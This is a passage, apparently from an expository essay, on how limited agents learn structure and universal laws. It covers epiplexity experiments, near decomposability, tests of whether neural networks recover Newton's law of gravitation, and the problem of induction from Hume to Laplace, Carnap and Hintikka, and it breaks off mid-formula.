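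Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence. Under their definition, two observers with different time limits need models of about the same length to predict one step. To predict many steps, the observer with less time needs a longer model, and the difference in length grows without limit as the board gets larger. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because a small change to the rule can destroy the gliders and everything else that makes the game interesting.

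### Three rules of the same length

Finzi and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler worlds called elementary cellular automata. Each is a single row of two-state cells, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

The researchers trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. They then estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of predicted rows (tokens are the units of data these networks read). The results differed greatly among the three rules.

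| Rule | A cell's next state | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
| 30 | The same as its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both off, otherwise the opposite | Almost none | As high as possible |
| 54 | Reversed if at least one neighbour is on, otherwise unchanged | High | Medium |

Under rule 15, the 48 reversals cancel out, so each cell ends up as a copy of the cell that started 48 places to its left. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress under rule 30. Under rule 54, which produces moving patterns that collide like gliders, the networks' predictions kept improving with more computation.

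But applying any of these rules to 64 cells for 48 steps takes only 3,072 updates, and doing so for the whole test set takes about 5 billion, far less computation than training the networks. A short program that applied rule 30 directly would therefore fit within the time limit and predict everything. Taken literally, the definition makes both quantities close to zero for all three rules. The experiment measures what one kind of network learns from examples. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they search only among networks instead of all programs. They believe this does not change the results qualitatively in most cases, but it changes them completely for rule 30.

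In another of their experiments, some networks predicted the state of rule 54 after 64 steps directly, while others worked step by step, writing out every fourth row. With little computation, the direct networks gave the shorter total description, and epiplexity rose as computation increased. Past a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave the shorter description, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned the rule itself. They expect such drops to be uncommon outside simple worlds, because simulating the physics behind natural data would take more computation than any physical observer is likely to have.

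### Working out what is missing

An agent usually sees only part of the state of its world. To study this, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 on a row of 32 cells for four steps, but hid up to five of the starting cells from the networks. Producing this data only requires running the rule and deleting a few cells, but predicting it is harder because *h* hidden cells leave 2^*h* possible starting rows.

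The networks eventually did as well as possible, with *h* bits of uncertainty left about the whole final row, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with *h*. This fits a strategy of applying the rule to every possible starting row and discarding those that conflict with the cells seen so far. With five hidden cells there are 32 rows to try, and with thirty there are about a billion. Epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells, because the networks had to learn a method of inference that the program producing the data did not contain. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the murderer and then invent the clues, while the reader has to infer the murderer from the clues.

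Sometimes there is a way to work backwards that takes less computation. In another experiment, the networks read sequences of eight symbols, in which each symbol's probability depended on the one before. They received some of these probabilities in advance and had to estimate the others by counting what had followed each symbol so far. Epiplexity was highest when some but not all of the probabilities were missing, because the networks then had to learn both to use the given ones and to count.

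### A short law that nobody can learn

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a random seed into a much longer sequence that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Solomonoff's universal mixture would soon predict the sequence almost perfectly, because the generator and the seed together make a short program. An observer with limited time would have to find the seed among about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, which would take about 10²² years at a billion guesses per second.

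Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to fast programs and a sequence of *n* bits,

$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < \text{time-bounded entropy} \le n + c, \qquad \text{epiplexity} \le c + n\varepsilon,$$

where *c* is a constant and ε, the advantage that a fast program can have over guessing, is negligible. The observer can do nothing better than treat the sequence as coin flips. A world can therefore have simple laws and still give a limited agent nothing to learn. The proof assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved, although modern cryptography depends on it.

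An agent can still learn something about a chaotic system whose exact state it cannot predict. The Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, magnify small errors so quickly that exact long-range forecasts are impossible. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to predict the state of this system after a time in which a small error typically grows about ten-trillion-fold. Giving the network the starting state did not improve its predictions, but it still learned which states are common and which are rare. Similarly, people can learn what July weather is usually like even though they cannot forecast the weather on a particular day next July.

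### Structure is not usefulness

Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can extract, whether or not that structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised epiplexity, because the network had to work out how the position could have arisen. Networks trained this way were later better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, likewise note that high epiplexity does not guarantee success at a goal. They add that the measured amount depends on the computing budget and the convention for encoding models, so comparisons should keep both fixed.

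The estimates are also rough. The simpler method takes a network's error on each new item during training, subtracts the error the final network would make on that item, and adds up the differences. The total is small for random data, because the predictions never improve, and for very simple data, because they improve immediately. The other method counts the bits needed to guide a second network through similar training. It is more rigorous but slower, and its estimates are typically several times smaller, although the two methods usually rank datasets similarly.

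We know little in theory about how much structure there is to find. Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources of *n*-bit data have an epiplexity of at least about log *n*, a very modest amount. The case that the world is rich in learnable structure therefore rests on observation, which raises the question of which features of the world provide that structure.

### Weakly connected parts

Simon proposed one such feature, *near decomposability*, in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles.

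Suppose two rooms, A and B, each have two cubicles of equal size. The temperature difference between the cubicles in a room halves every ten minutes, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures halves every ten hours.

| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26.0° | 18.0° | 16.0° | 12.0° |
| 1 hour | 21.8° | 21.7° | 14.3° | 14.2° |
| 2 days | 18.1° | 18.1° | 17.9° | 17.9° |

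An observer can ignore room B when predicting room A over the first hour. The predicted average for room A is then 22°, which is wrong by less than 0.3°. After that, one thermometer per room is enough. If A's cubicles had started at 30° and 14° instead, the average would have been the same and the later temperatures would hardly have changed. Simon claims more generally that each group behaves almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run groups affect one another only through summary quantities such as averages.

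A building with ten rooms of ten cubicles has 4,950 pairs of cubicles that might exchange heat. An observer who relies on the grouping into rooms needs to consider only 450 pairs of cubicles that share a room and 45 pairs of rooms.

Simon granted that few imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but argued that such systems are common in nature. For example, the bonds that hold a molecule together are often about ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds between molecules. He reasoned that complex things develop much faster from parts that are already stable, so most of the complex things that exist were built this way. Even systems that otherwise fit have exceptions. In an economy, most industries trade heavily with only a few others, but consumers buy from nearly all of them.

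Simon also saw that our evidence may be biased. If some important complex systems lack this structure, we may largely fail to notice them, because understanding them would take more memory or calculation than we have.

The Game of Life has only one of the two properties Simon described. Nothing in it can spread faster than one cell per step, so two gliders 200 cells apart cannot affect each other for about 100 steps, and an observer can treat them separately until then. But when gliders meet, no summary quantity is enough to predict the result, because shifting one glider by a single cell can determine whether the collision leaves a block or nothing.

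### Details that stop mattering

Large-scale behaviour also often depends on only a few combinations of small-scale details. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) show this in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, using a model of particles hopping along a line. At each step, a particle stays where it is or moves up to three places left or right. The model has seven parameters, one for the probability of each of these outcomes.

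Two versions of the model show why most of these parameters stop mattering. In one, all seven hops are equally likely. In the other, a particle never moves exactly two places, and the remaining five hops are equally likely. In both, a single hop has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.

Suppose the first version is true. After one step, an observer who saw ten particles would have a 97% chance of identifying the correct version, since any particle two places from its start rules out the second. After 100 steps, both versions give nearly the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 20 places. An observer who saw only these final positions would need about 25 million particles to favour the correct version by 100 to 1. So this observer cannot learn the separate probabilities but can predict the cloud of particles very well without them.

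Machta and colleagues measure this with the Fisher information matrix *g*. If the parameters θ change by small amounts δθ, the predictions change by

$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu,\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\, \delta\theta^\mu\, \delta\theta^\nu,$$

and the amount of data needed to detect the change is proportional to 1/*ds*². After one step of the hopping model, all seven parameters are equally easy to measure. After several steps, the easiest combinations to measure are the rate at which particles appear or disappear, then their average drift, then how fast they spread out. Every other combination becomes rapidly harder to measure. The same pattern appears in models from several sciences, including one of chemical signals in cells, where some combinations would take ten billion times as much data to measure as others.

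A similar result holds for a model of a magnet with 13 parameters. The model is a grid of 64 × 64 tiny magnets at the critical temperature, where the magnet is about to lose its magnetism. As the observed share of the tiny magnets shrank, only two combinations of parameters stayed easy to measure: the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the external magnetic field.

These results depend on what the observer measures. Both models need all their parameters at the smallest scale, and experiments that isolate one parameter at a time would not show that only a few parameter combinations matter. In physics, the separation between small and large scales explains why so few matter. Machta and colleagues note that many models in biology and elsewhere show the same pattern without a clear separation of scales, so this explanation does not directly apply to them.

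*Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of simplification. One describes a system's *state* more coarsely, as when one thermometer reading describes a whole room. The other reduces the number of *parameters* that matter, as in the hopping model. The first can be possible without the second. In the Game of Life, for example, gliders give an excellent coarse description of the state, but they depend on the exact rule.

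### How much of the world has shortcuts?

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, emphasizes what agents cannot simplify. A system is *computationally irreducible* if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. Wolfram thinks the world is full of such systems. The Game of Life gives this view some support because its patterns can act as a computer running any program. By Turing's proof about the halting problem, no method can therefore tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

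Wolfram argues that every irreducible system must still contain infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", features that an observer can predict without running every step. On this view, brains survive by exploiting these pockets, concepts correspond to them, and science progresses by finding more. Human languages have around 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might be able to use many more concepts. Abstraction keeps the number of concepts down by letting one, such as "big cat", cover both lions and tigers.

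Infinitely many pockets of reducibility can exist without any of them being useful. An observer might easily predict that a distant block will stay where it is, yet be unable to predict anything it cares about. Wolfram admits that our present vocabulary seems sufficient partly because we invented it to describe what we already cared about. This resembles Simon's worry that we mainly notice the systems we can understand.

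Wolfram also concludes that no finite set of concepts can be complete, so an agent will eventually meet something that its concepts cannot describe. How soon this happens depends on the environment. Boards of the Game of Life that start at random usually settle into scattered debris, mostly blocks and blinkers (rows of three cells that alternate between horizontal and vertical), so a short catalogue of patterns covers most of what is left. If someone arranges gliders into a working computer, an agent can still use the catalogue to identify the gliders, but not to predict the result of the calculation.

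## How can a small agent represent a large universe under universal laws?

Coarse concepts such as gliders save an agent computation. A universal law, meaning a general statement held to apply at all places and times, mainly saves it memory. The saving becomes clear if we separate three things that an agent might store about a universe of moving bodies:

- the *state*, which is where every body is, how it is moving and how heavy it is
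- the *rule* by which the state changes, such as Newton's laws of motion and gravitation
- the agent's own *location*, which picks out the part of the state that surrounds it.

Suppose each body takes 200 bits to describe and the rule takes 300.

| | 1,000 bodies | 10²² bodies |
|---|---|---|
| State | 200,000 bits | 2 × 10²⁴ bits |
| Rule | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Location (which body the agent is on) | 10 bits | 74 bits |

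The state grows in proportion to the universe, while the rule stays the same size. The location hardly grows, because doubling the number of bodies adds only one bit to an address. Da Costa and colleagues similarly divide an agent's model into hidden states, parameters and a causal graph, where the parameters and graph together correspond to the rule.

An agent on Earth can therefore store the whole rule but only the nearby part of the state. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to ours, has about twice the Sun's mass but is about 276,000 times as far from Earth as the Sun is. Its pull on Earth is tens of billions of times weaker than the Sun's, so the agent can ignore it.

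An agent needs to know where it is to predict what will happen to it, which is easy to overlook because people usually know their location. Suppose a Game of Life board contains two identical blocks, and a glider is heading for one of them. An observer that knew the rule and the state of every cell, and could see that it was beside a block but not which one, could not tell whether the glider was coming its way.

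### One sentence for every pair of bodies

Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line because it uses quantifiers, phrases such as "for every body". In logical notation, where ∀ means "for every", it reads

$$\forall x\,\forall y\;\Big(x \neq y \;\rightarrow\; F_{xy} = \frac{G\,m_x m_y}{r_{xy}^2}\Big).$$

Here *F* is the force between two bodies, *m* is a body's mass, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. *x* and *y* are placeholders for any body, unlike the variables in a causal model, which are quantities such as rainfall. To use the law, an agent substitutes particular bodies for *x* and *y* and fills in the masses and the distance. The sentence that states the law is the same length whether it covers ten bodies, which form 45 pairs, or 10²² bodies, which form about 5 × 10⁴³.

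A causal graph lists each arrow separately. If each of ten bodies affects how the others move a moment later, the graph needs 90 arrows, and an eleventh body adds 20 more. The law for how bodies affect one another generates the right graph for any number of them. Tenenbaum and Niyogi (2003), in *Learning Causal Laws*, argue that psychologists who describe people's causal knowledge only as networks leave out the laws that generate those networks. On their account, people learn about new causal systems so effectively because they know laws that make some networks more plausible than others.

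Exceptions make a rule long. Suppose that in the universe of 1,000 bodies, the attraction of 100 bodies follows a power of the distance other than the square, and that this power differs from body to body. For each exception, the agent needs 10 bits to name the body and perhaps 20 to state the power. The rule grows from 300 bits to 3,300, which is eleven times the length of the rule for the universe with 10²² bodies.

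For the large universe to be simpler as a whole, its starting state must also be simple. A Game of Life board with a trillion cells takes few bits to describe if it starts with a single glider, because the rule determines everything that follows. If every cell starts on or off at random, the description takes a trillion bits.

A large universe gives an agent a shorter description of its own experience only if the universe's rule and the agent's location in it together take fewer bits than the experience itself. For example, a very short program can print every possible string of 1,000 bits, so the full collection is simpler to describe than almost any of its members. But an agent whose observations make up one of those strings needs 1,000 bits to specify which one, so it could have written the string out instead.

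### Newton's Moon test

Newton's law treats a falling stone and the Moon alike. If we put Earth in place of *x* and divide the force by the mass of *y*, the acceleration of *y* is

$$a = \frac{G\,m_{\text{Earth}}}{r^2}.$$

The mass of *y* cancels, so its acceleration depends only on its distance from the centre of the Earth. A stone at the surface is one Earth radius from the centre and accelerates at 9.81 m/s². The Moon is about 60 radii away, so the law predicts 9.81 ÷ 60² = 0.00273 m/s².

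We can work out the Moon's actual acceleration without any theory of gravity. A body that moves steadily round a circle of radius *r* in time *T* accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*². Sixty Earth radii are 3.82 × 10⁸ metres, and 27.3 days are 2.36 × 10⁶ seconds, so

$$a = \frac{4\pi^2 \times 3.82 \times 10^8}{(2.36 \times 10^6)^2} = 0.00271 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The two figures agree to within about half a percent. The prediction would be 0.16 m/s² if the pull weakened in proportion to distance, and 0.00005 m/s² if it weakened with the cube of the distance. The power that fits the two accelerations exactly is 2.001.

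This close agreement is partly luck. The Moon's average distance is nearer 60.3 Earth radii, which gives a predicted acceleration of 0.00270, while the actual value is 0.00273, a gap of 1%. The law explains most of this gap. It applies to every pair of bodies in both directions, so the Moon also pulls on the Earth. Because the Moon has 1/81 of the Earth's mass, its pull raises their acceleration relative to each other by 1.2%.

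The calculation combines measurements with claims that go well beyond them.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Bodies near the ground accelerate at 9.81 m/s² | Measurement |
| The Earth's radius is 6,371 km, and the Moon is about 60 radii away | Measurement |
| The Moon goes round the Earth in 27.3 days | Measurement |
| The Moon accelerates at 0.00271 m/s² | Calculation, treating the orbit as a circle |
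| The Earth pulls as if all its mass were at its centre | Proof, assuming an inverse-square law and a round Earth |
| The pull follows the inverse square at every distance | Extrapolation from two distances |
| Every pair of bodies attracts in the same way | Extrapolation from one attracting body |

The planets allow the inverse-square law to be tested at more distances, though with a different attracting body, the Sun. Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to go round, so its acceleration is 5.20 ÷ 11.86², or 1/27.05, of the Earth's. The law predicts 1/5.20², or 1/27.04. Applying the law to every body in the universe is still an extrapolation from a few such cases, and the arithmetic does not justify it.

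### Why one orbit is not enough

Newton could not have established the inverse-square law from the Moon's orbit alone, however precisely he measured it. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares inverse-square attraction with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance, using units in which both laws give an acceleration of 1 at a distance of 1. A body that starts at that distance, moving sideways at a speed of 1, follows the same circle at the same speed under both laws, so even a perfect recording of any length could not show which law was true.

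A different experiment easily distinguishes the two laws. If the body starts from rest at a distance of 2, it accelerates at 1/4 under the inverse-square law and at 2 under the spring-like law. After 0.4 units of time, the two predicted distances differ by 0.14. With an instrument whose typical error is 0.1, an agent that picked the law with the closer prediction would be wrong about 25% of the time after one release, but only 1.5% after averaging ten. Newton's falling stone also helped distinguish between laws, because it showed the strength of the pull at a second distance.

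Yuan and Liu prove a general version of this. Under some technical conditions, an agent can recover the true law to any accuracy exactly when, for every two different candidate laws, some available experiment would tell them apart. They also work out how much the experiments cost. If the agent assumes only that the law changes no faster than a certain rate from one state to the next, the budget it needs grows as

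$$\varepsilon^{-(d+4)/2},$$

where ε is the squared error it will accept and *d* is the number of quantities on which the law depends. For a body moving in a plane, *d* is 4 (two numbers for position and two for velocity), so halving the error takes 16 times the budget. An agent that already knew the law to be a power of the distance, and had only to find the power, would need about twice the budget. Assuming a short law therefore saves experiments as well as memory, provided the assumption is true.

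### Learning the general principle first

An agent can generalise from particular cases before it understands them, because evidence pooled across many cases can settle a general principle while most of the details are still unresolved.

Suppose an agent finds 20 boxes, each with ten switches and a lamp. Under one theory, exactly one switch in each box works the lamp, though not the same one in every box. Under a rival theory, the lamp lights half the time, whichever switch the agent presses. The agent presses one switch on each box, and two of the lamps light. The probability of this sequence of results is 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸ = 0.0015 under the first theory and 0.5²⁰ = 0.00000095 under the second, so the evidence favours the first by nearly 1,600 to one. Yet in 18 of the boxes, the agent has ruled out only one of the ten switches. The first theory also reduces later work, because the agent can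 stop testing a box as soon as one switch lights the lamp.

Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum (2011) looked for the same effect at the most abstract level in *Learning a Theory of Causality*. The learner in their simulations observes which events occur together in several causal systems. From this it tries to infer a causal model of each system and, at the same time, a theory of causality that all the systems obey. The candidate theories, which include the one behind causal graphs, are written in a logical language with quantifiers. For example, a theory might include the statement that nothing can influence itself through a chain of other things.

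The learner identified the correct theory relatively quickly, often before it had worked out the individual systems. Goodman and colleagues call this the "blessing of abstraction". Learning the theory and the systems together was almost as efficient as starting with the correct theory.

The result assumes that all the systems obey the same theory and that the language can express it, so the learner never faces a world outside its hypothesis space. If half of the 20 boxes worked in some third way, pooling them would mislead the agent. The result also assumes that the learner weighs the theories by Bayes' rule, so the simulations show that learning an abstract principle may take little data, but not how much computation it takes to find one.

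Goodman and colleagues conclude that the most efficient design may be to build in a powerful learning mechanism and some perceptual aids, and let the learner work out the notion of causality for itself. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* notes that their position, which they call "minimal nativism", still includes some innate abstract knowledge as well as special mechanisms for analysing sensory input.

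*Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships* reports experiments with human learners, whom the simulations did not include. When participants chose which intervention to try next, they seemed to balance learning about the system in front of them with learning general principles that would help with later systems.

### Predicting orbits without finding the law

If pooled evidence can settle an abstract theory early, we might expect a learner that observes millions of solar systems to find the law of gravitation. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a transformer. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, recorded their bodies' positions at regular intervals, and trained the transformer to predict the next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation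 in position.

They then gave the network new tasks, on the principle that how an agent generalises from a few examples reveals its world model. For each task, they briefly retrained the network on a small amount of data about a new quantity, then examined its predictions for other cases.

1. In 100 small datasets, the new quantity was a simple function of the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.
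2. For the planets of our own solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces along each orbit. Its predictions of the rest were poor.
3. For 10,000 simulated systems, the network learned to predict the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues then used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which does not involve distance at all.

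As a check, they ran the last test on a very simple method that had access to the true states. This method predicted each force by averaging the forces in the two most similar known cases, and the formula search recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

This comparison is a little unfair to the network. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another and on the star, so a planet's own mass had no effect on the orbits. The force on a planet does depend on its mass, so no learner could work out the strength of the force from the positions alone, whereas the simple method was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data, which is enough to fix the effect of the masses on that orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly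 move. The search again found a wrong formula, in which the force fell off exponentially with distance. I therefore think the main conclusion holds, that a network can predict orbits extremely well without acquiring anything that works like a law of gravitation.

### Forgetting the past helps

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure to the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and it learned this only roughly. A network needs accurate positions to compute the distance between objects, and it needs that distance to compute the force.

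Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle its own small errors. The network then predicted orbits well, but its method depended on how many past positions it could use. When it could use 100, a simple readout of its internal activity gave the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly. When it could use only two, the reverse was true.

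The first network resembles Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses before anyone had a law that explained them. It fits a curve to the past and continues it. The second cannot do this, because two points do not determine an ellipse. But two points are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

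where **a** is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. So a tighter limit on memory pushed the network towards the more general rule. It did not make the forecasts better. The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points averages out the noise.

The equation also implies that any accurate predictor given only the last two positions must compute something close to the acceleration, so the presence of the force inside the network is not surprising. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. All their planets orbited identical stars, so the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass. They acknowledge that their readout can detect only what the researcher already knows to look for, and that the network does not output an equation.

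### Building in part of the law

Another approach is to build some of the structure of the law into the network, including the fact that the law applies to every body. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added a component that applies one learned function to every pair of bodies and sums the results. The average squared error of the network's long-range forecasts fell from 0.203 to 0.063 square astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). But the forecasts still broke down when the researchers added bodies to a system. Using the same function for every pair does not ensure that the function is right for systems unlike those in the training data.

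Christou and colleagues also repeated the force test, with 25 known forces per orbit. They scored the predicted directions from −1 to 1, where 1 means exactly right. The best of nine versions of their network averaged 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain version. Its score fell to 0.41 when the star's mass doubled. A score of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, although the true force always points at the star. These scores come from a single training run.

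*Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026) reports a larger improvement from a small amount of built-in structure, including a channel through which a system can lose energy. Models without such structure often went badly wrong over long forecasts and when the researchers changed a physical parameter. With the structure in place, the data were enough to determine most of the remaining physics. But the researchers had to supply the structure themselves, and they say their work is not unsupervised law discovery.

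### A wrong prediction may come from the wrong state

Vafa and colleagues' network predicted well without the law. An agent can also have the law and predict badly if it applies the law to the wrong state, as an astronomer would by using Newton's law with the wrong mass for the Sun. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss* (2026) tested video-generating models that had learned only to predict images. When given two seconds of preceding video, five out of six models reproduced all the kinds of physical behaviour tested. The paper therefore cautions that a physically wrong video may result from a wrong state even when the model has the right law.

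All these networks learned from recordings chosen by someone else, whereas Yuan and Liu's result concerns agents that can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) lets language models experiment on simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had up to 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. It stated the correct law and identified which property of the particles produces the pull and which resists acceleration. This is a single published example, and two-dimensional gravity is a textbook topic, so the model may have recognised the law from its training text and used the experiments to confirm it.

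## What justifies believing that a law holds everywhere?

The Moon test supports Newton's law of gravitation at two distances from one planet, but the law covers every pair of bodies there will ever be. In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what could justify a step like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To infer anything about unobserved cases from observed ones, we have to assume that the two are alike.
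2. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because there is no contradiction in the idea that nature will change its course tomorrow.
3. Experience cannot support it either. The future has resembled the past until now, but to conclude that it will go on doing so, we would have to rely on the assumption itself.

Hume concluded that habit leads us to expect unobserved cases to resemble those we have observed. More computation or memory would not justify this expectation, because we would still lack data on the unobserved cases.

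### Laplace's rule and the probability of a law

Perhaps an agent can do without proof and settle for a high probability. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this. Suppose each raven has the same unknown chance θ of being black, and the agent initially considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that the first *s* ravens are all black is then

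$$\int_0^1 \theta^s \, d\theta = \frac{1}{s+1}.$$

Dividing the probability of *s* + *n* black ravens by the probability of *s* gives the chance that the next *n* will be black, given that the first *s* were:

$$\frac{1/(s+n+1)}{1/(s+1)} = \frac{s+1}{s+n+1}.$$

Hutter (2007) recounts in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Laplace believed that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215.

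The rule works much less well for laws. After a thousand black ravens, it gives a probability of about 99.9% that the next one is black, but only about 50% that the next thousand all are, and about 0.1% that the next million all are. The probability approaches zero as the number of future ravens grows. So the agent assigns zero probability to the claim that every raven in an endless series is black, however many black ravens it has seen.

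This happens because the agent's estimated chance of failure falls too slowly. After *s* successes, it gives the next case a 1/(*s* + 2) chance of failing. These chances get smaller, but their sum grows without limit, however late in the series we start adding.

The problem also arises when the number of ravens is finite. If there are a million ravens and the agent has seen a thousand, all black, the rule gives a probability of about 0.1% that all million are black. Hutter points out that scientists, by contrast, are confident that all ravens are black even though they have examined only a tiny fraction of them.

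### Carnap and Popper accept the zero

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap generalised Laplace's rule by adding an adjustable number λ, which sets how slowly the agent learns. With two possible outcomes, the probability of another success after *s* in a row is

$$\frac{s + \lambda/2}{s + \lambda}.$$

Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Laws have probability zero for every positive λ, while λ = 0 makes the agent certain after a single success.

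Carnap responded in 1950 that nobody needs a law to be probable. An engineer who calls a law reliable is willing to bet that the next bridge, or every bridge built in one career, will conform to it, but need not bet on every bridge in the universe. After a thousand successes, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance that the next ten cases will all conform, which is enough for most purposes.

An agent could also weaken the law and believe only that nearly all ravens are black. After a thousand black ravens, the probability that θ, the proportion of ravens that are black, is at least 0.99 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰¹, or 99.996%. Hutter considers this option reasonable but unattractive. The history of Newton's law of gravity gives it some support, because the law turned out not to be exactly true, but the weaker claim that it is very nearly right for the planets is still correct. Mercury's orbit turns by about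 43 seconds of arc per century more than the law predicts, which Einstein explained in 1915 with a different theory of gravity.

Karl Popper drew a more radical conclusion from this zero probability. The more a theory rules out, the less probable it is, and scientists want theories that rule out a great deal. Popper therefore thought that they should propose bold laws and try to refute them, rather than aim for probable theories, because a single non-black raven disproves the law that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens can prove it. He called a law that had survived severe tests "corroborated", which described its past performance without predicting its future performance.

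The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that Popper's notion of corroboration cannot guide action without relying on induction. Suppose an engineer can choose between a design based on a well-tested law and one based on a new, untested conjecture. If corroboration concerns only the past, it gives no reason to expect the well-tested design to be safer. If it does give such a reason, it relies on the induction that Popper rejected. This objection seems hard to avoid for an agent that has to make such choices.

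### Giving the law some probability at the outset

The zero comes from the prior of Laplace's agent, which spreads belief evenly over a continuous range of values of θ. Any single value, including θ = 1, therefore has probability zero before the agent has seen a raven. Bayes' rule updates this probability by multiplying it, so it stays zero however many ravens the agent sees.

The remedy is to give the law itself some probability at the start, as Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed for simple laws in 1921. Jaakko Hintikka's *A Two-Dimensional Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1966) built this idea into Carnap's type of system. Two properties, being a raven and being black, define four kinds of thing. Hintikka's agent gives a positive prior to each hypothesis about which of these kinds exist. "All ravens are black" means that one of the kinds, non-black ravens, has no members. A second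 adjustable number, α, controls how cautious the agent is about such claims. When α is infinite, they get probability zero, as in Carnap's system.

For a simple calculation, suppose the law has a prior of *w* and Laplace's alternative has the rest. The law predicts *s* successes with certainty, and the alternative gives them a probability of 1/(*s* + 1), so the odds in favour of the law become

$$\frac{w}{1-w} \times (s+1).$$

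With a prior of 1% and a thousand successes, the odds are 1,001 to 99, which is a probability of 91%.

| Prior for the law | After 1,000 successes | After 1,000,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |

The result also depends on which alternative the law is compared with. Laplace's agent learns to expect black ravens, so its predictions become harder to distinguish from the law's. If the only alternative were that each raven had a 50% chance of being black, seven black ravens would raise the law's probability from 1% to 56%.

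Solomonoff's universal mixture includes this remedy automatically, because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes its prior for "all ravens are black" as the total weight of the programs that never print a non-black raven. Observing one non-black raven reduces the law's probability to zero.

A black raven can sometimes even *lower* the mixture's confidence in the law, as the paper's title indicates. The statistician I. J. Good used a simple example to show that this can happen to any Bayesian, because whether an instance of a law supports it depends on what else the agent believes. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a million other birds. One has 100 ravens, all black, and the other has 1,000 black ravens and one white raven. An agent picks a bird at random and gets a black raven.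 That result is about ten times as likely in the world with the white raven, so the agent should become less confident that all ravens are black.

### What the evidence cannot add

In the table, the probability that the law holds everywhere after a thousand successes ranges from 0 to 99.9%, depending on the prior. The successes multiply the odds in favor of the law by 1,001, but only because the alternative gave them a lower probability than the law did. They would not change the odds between the law and an alternative that made the same predictions.

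Consider the rivals of the form "the first *t* cases conform and later ones do not". Suppose the law has a prior of ½, and the rivals share the other half, with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{t(t+1)}$$

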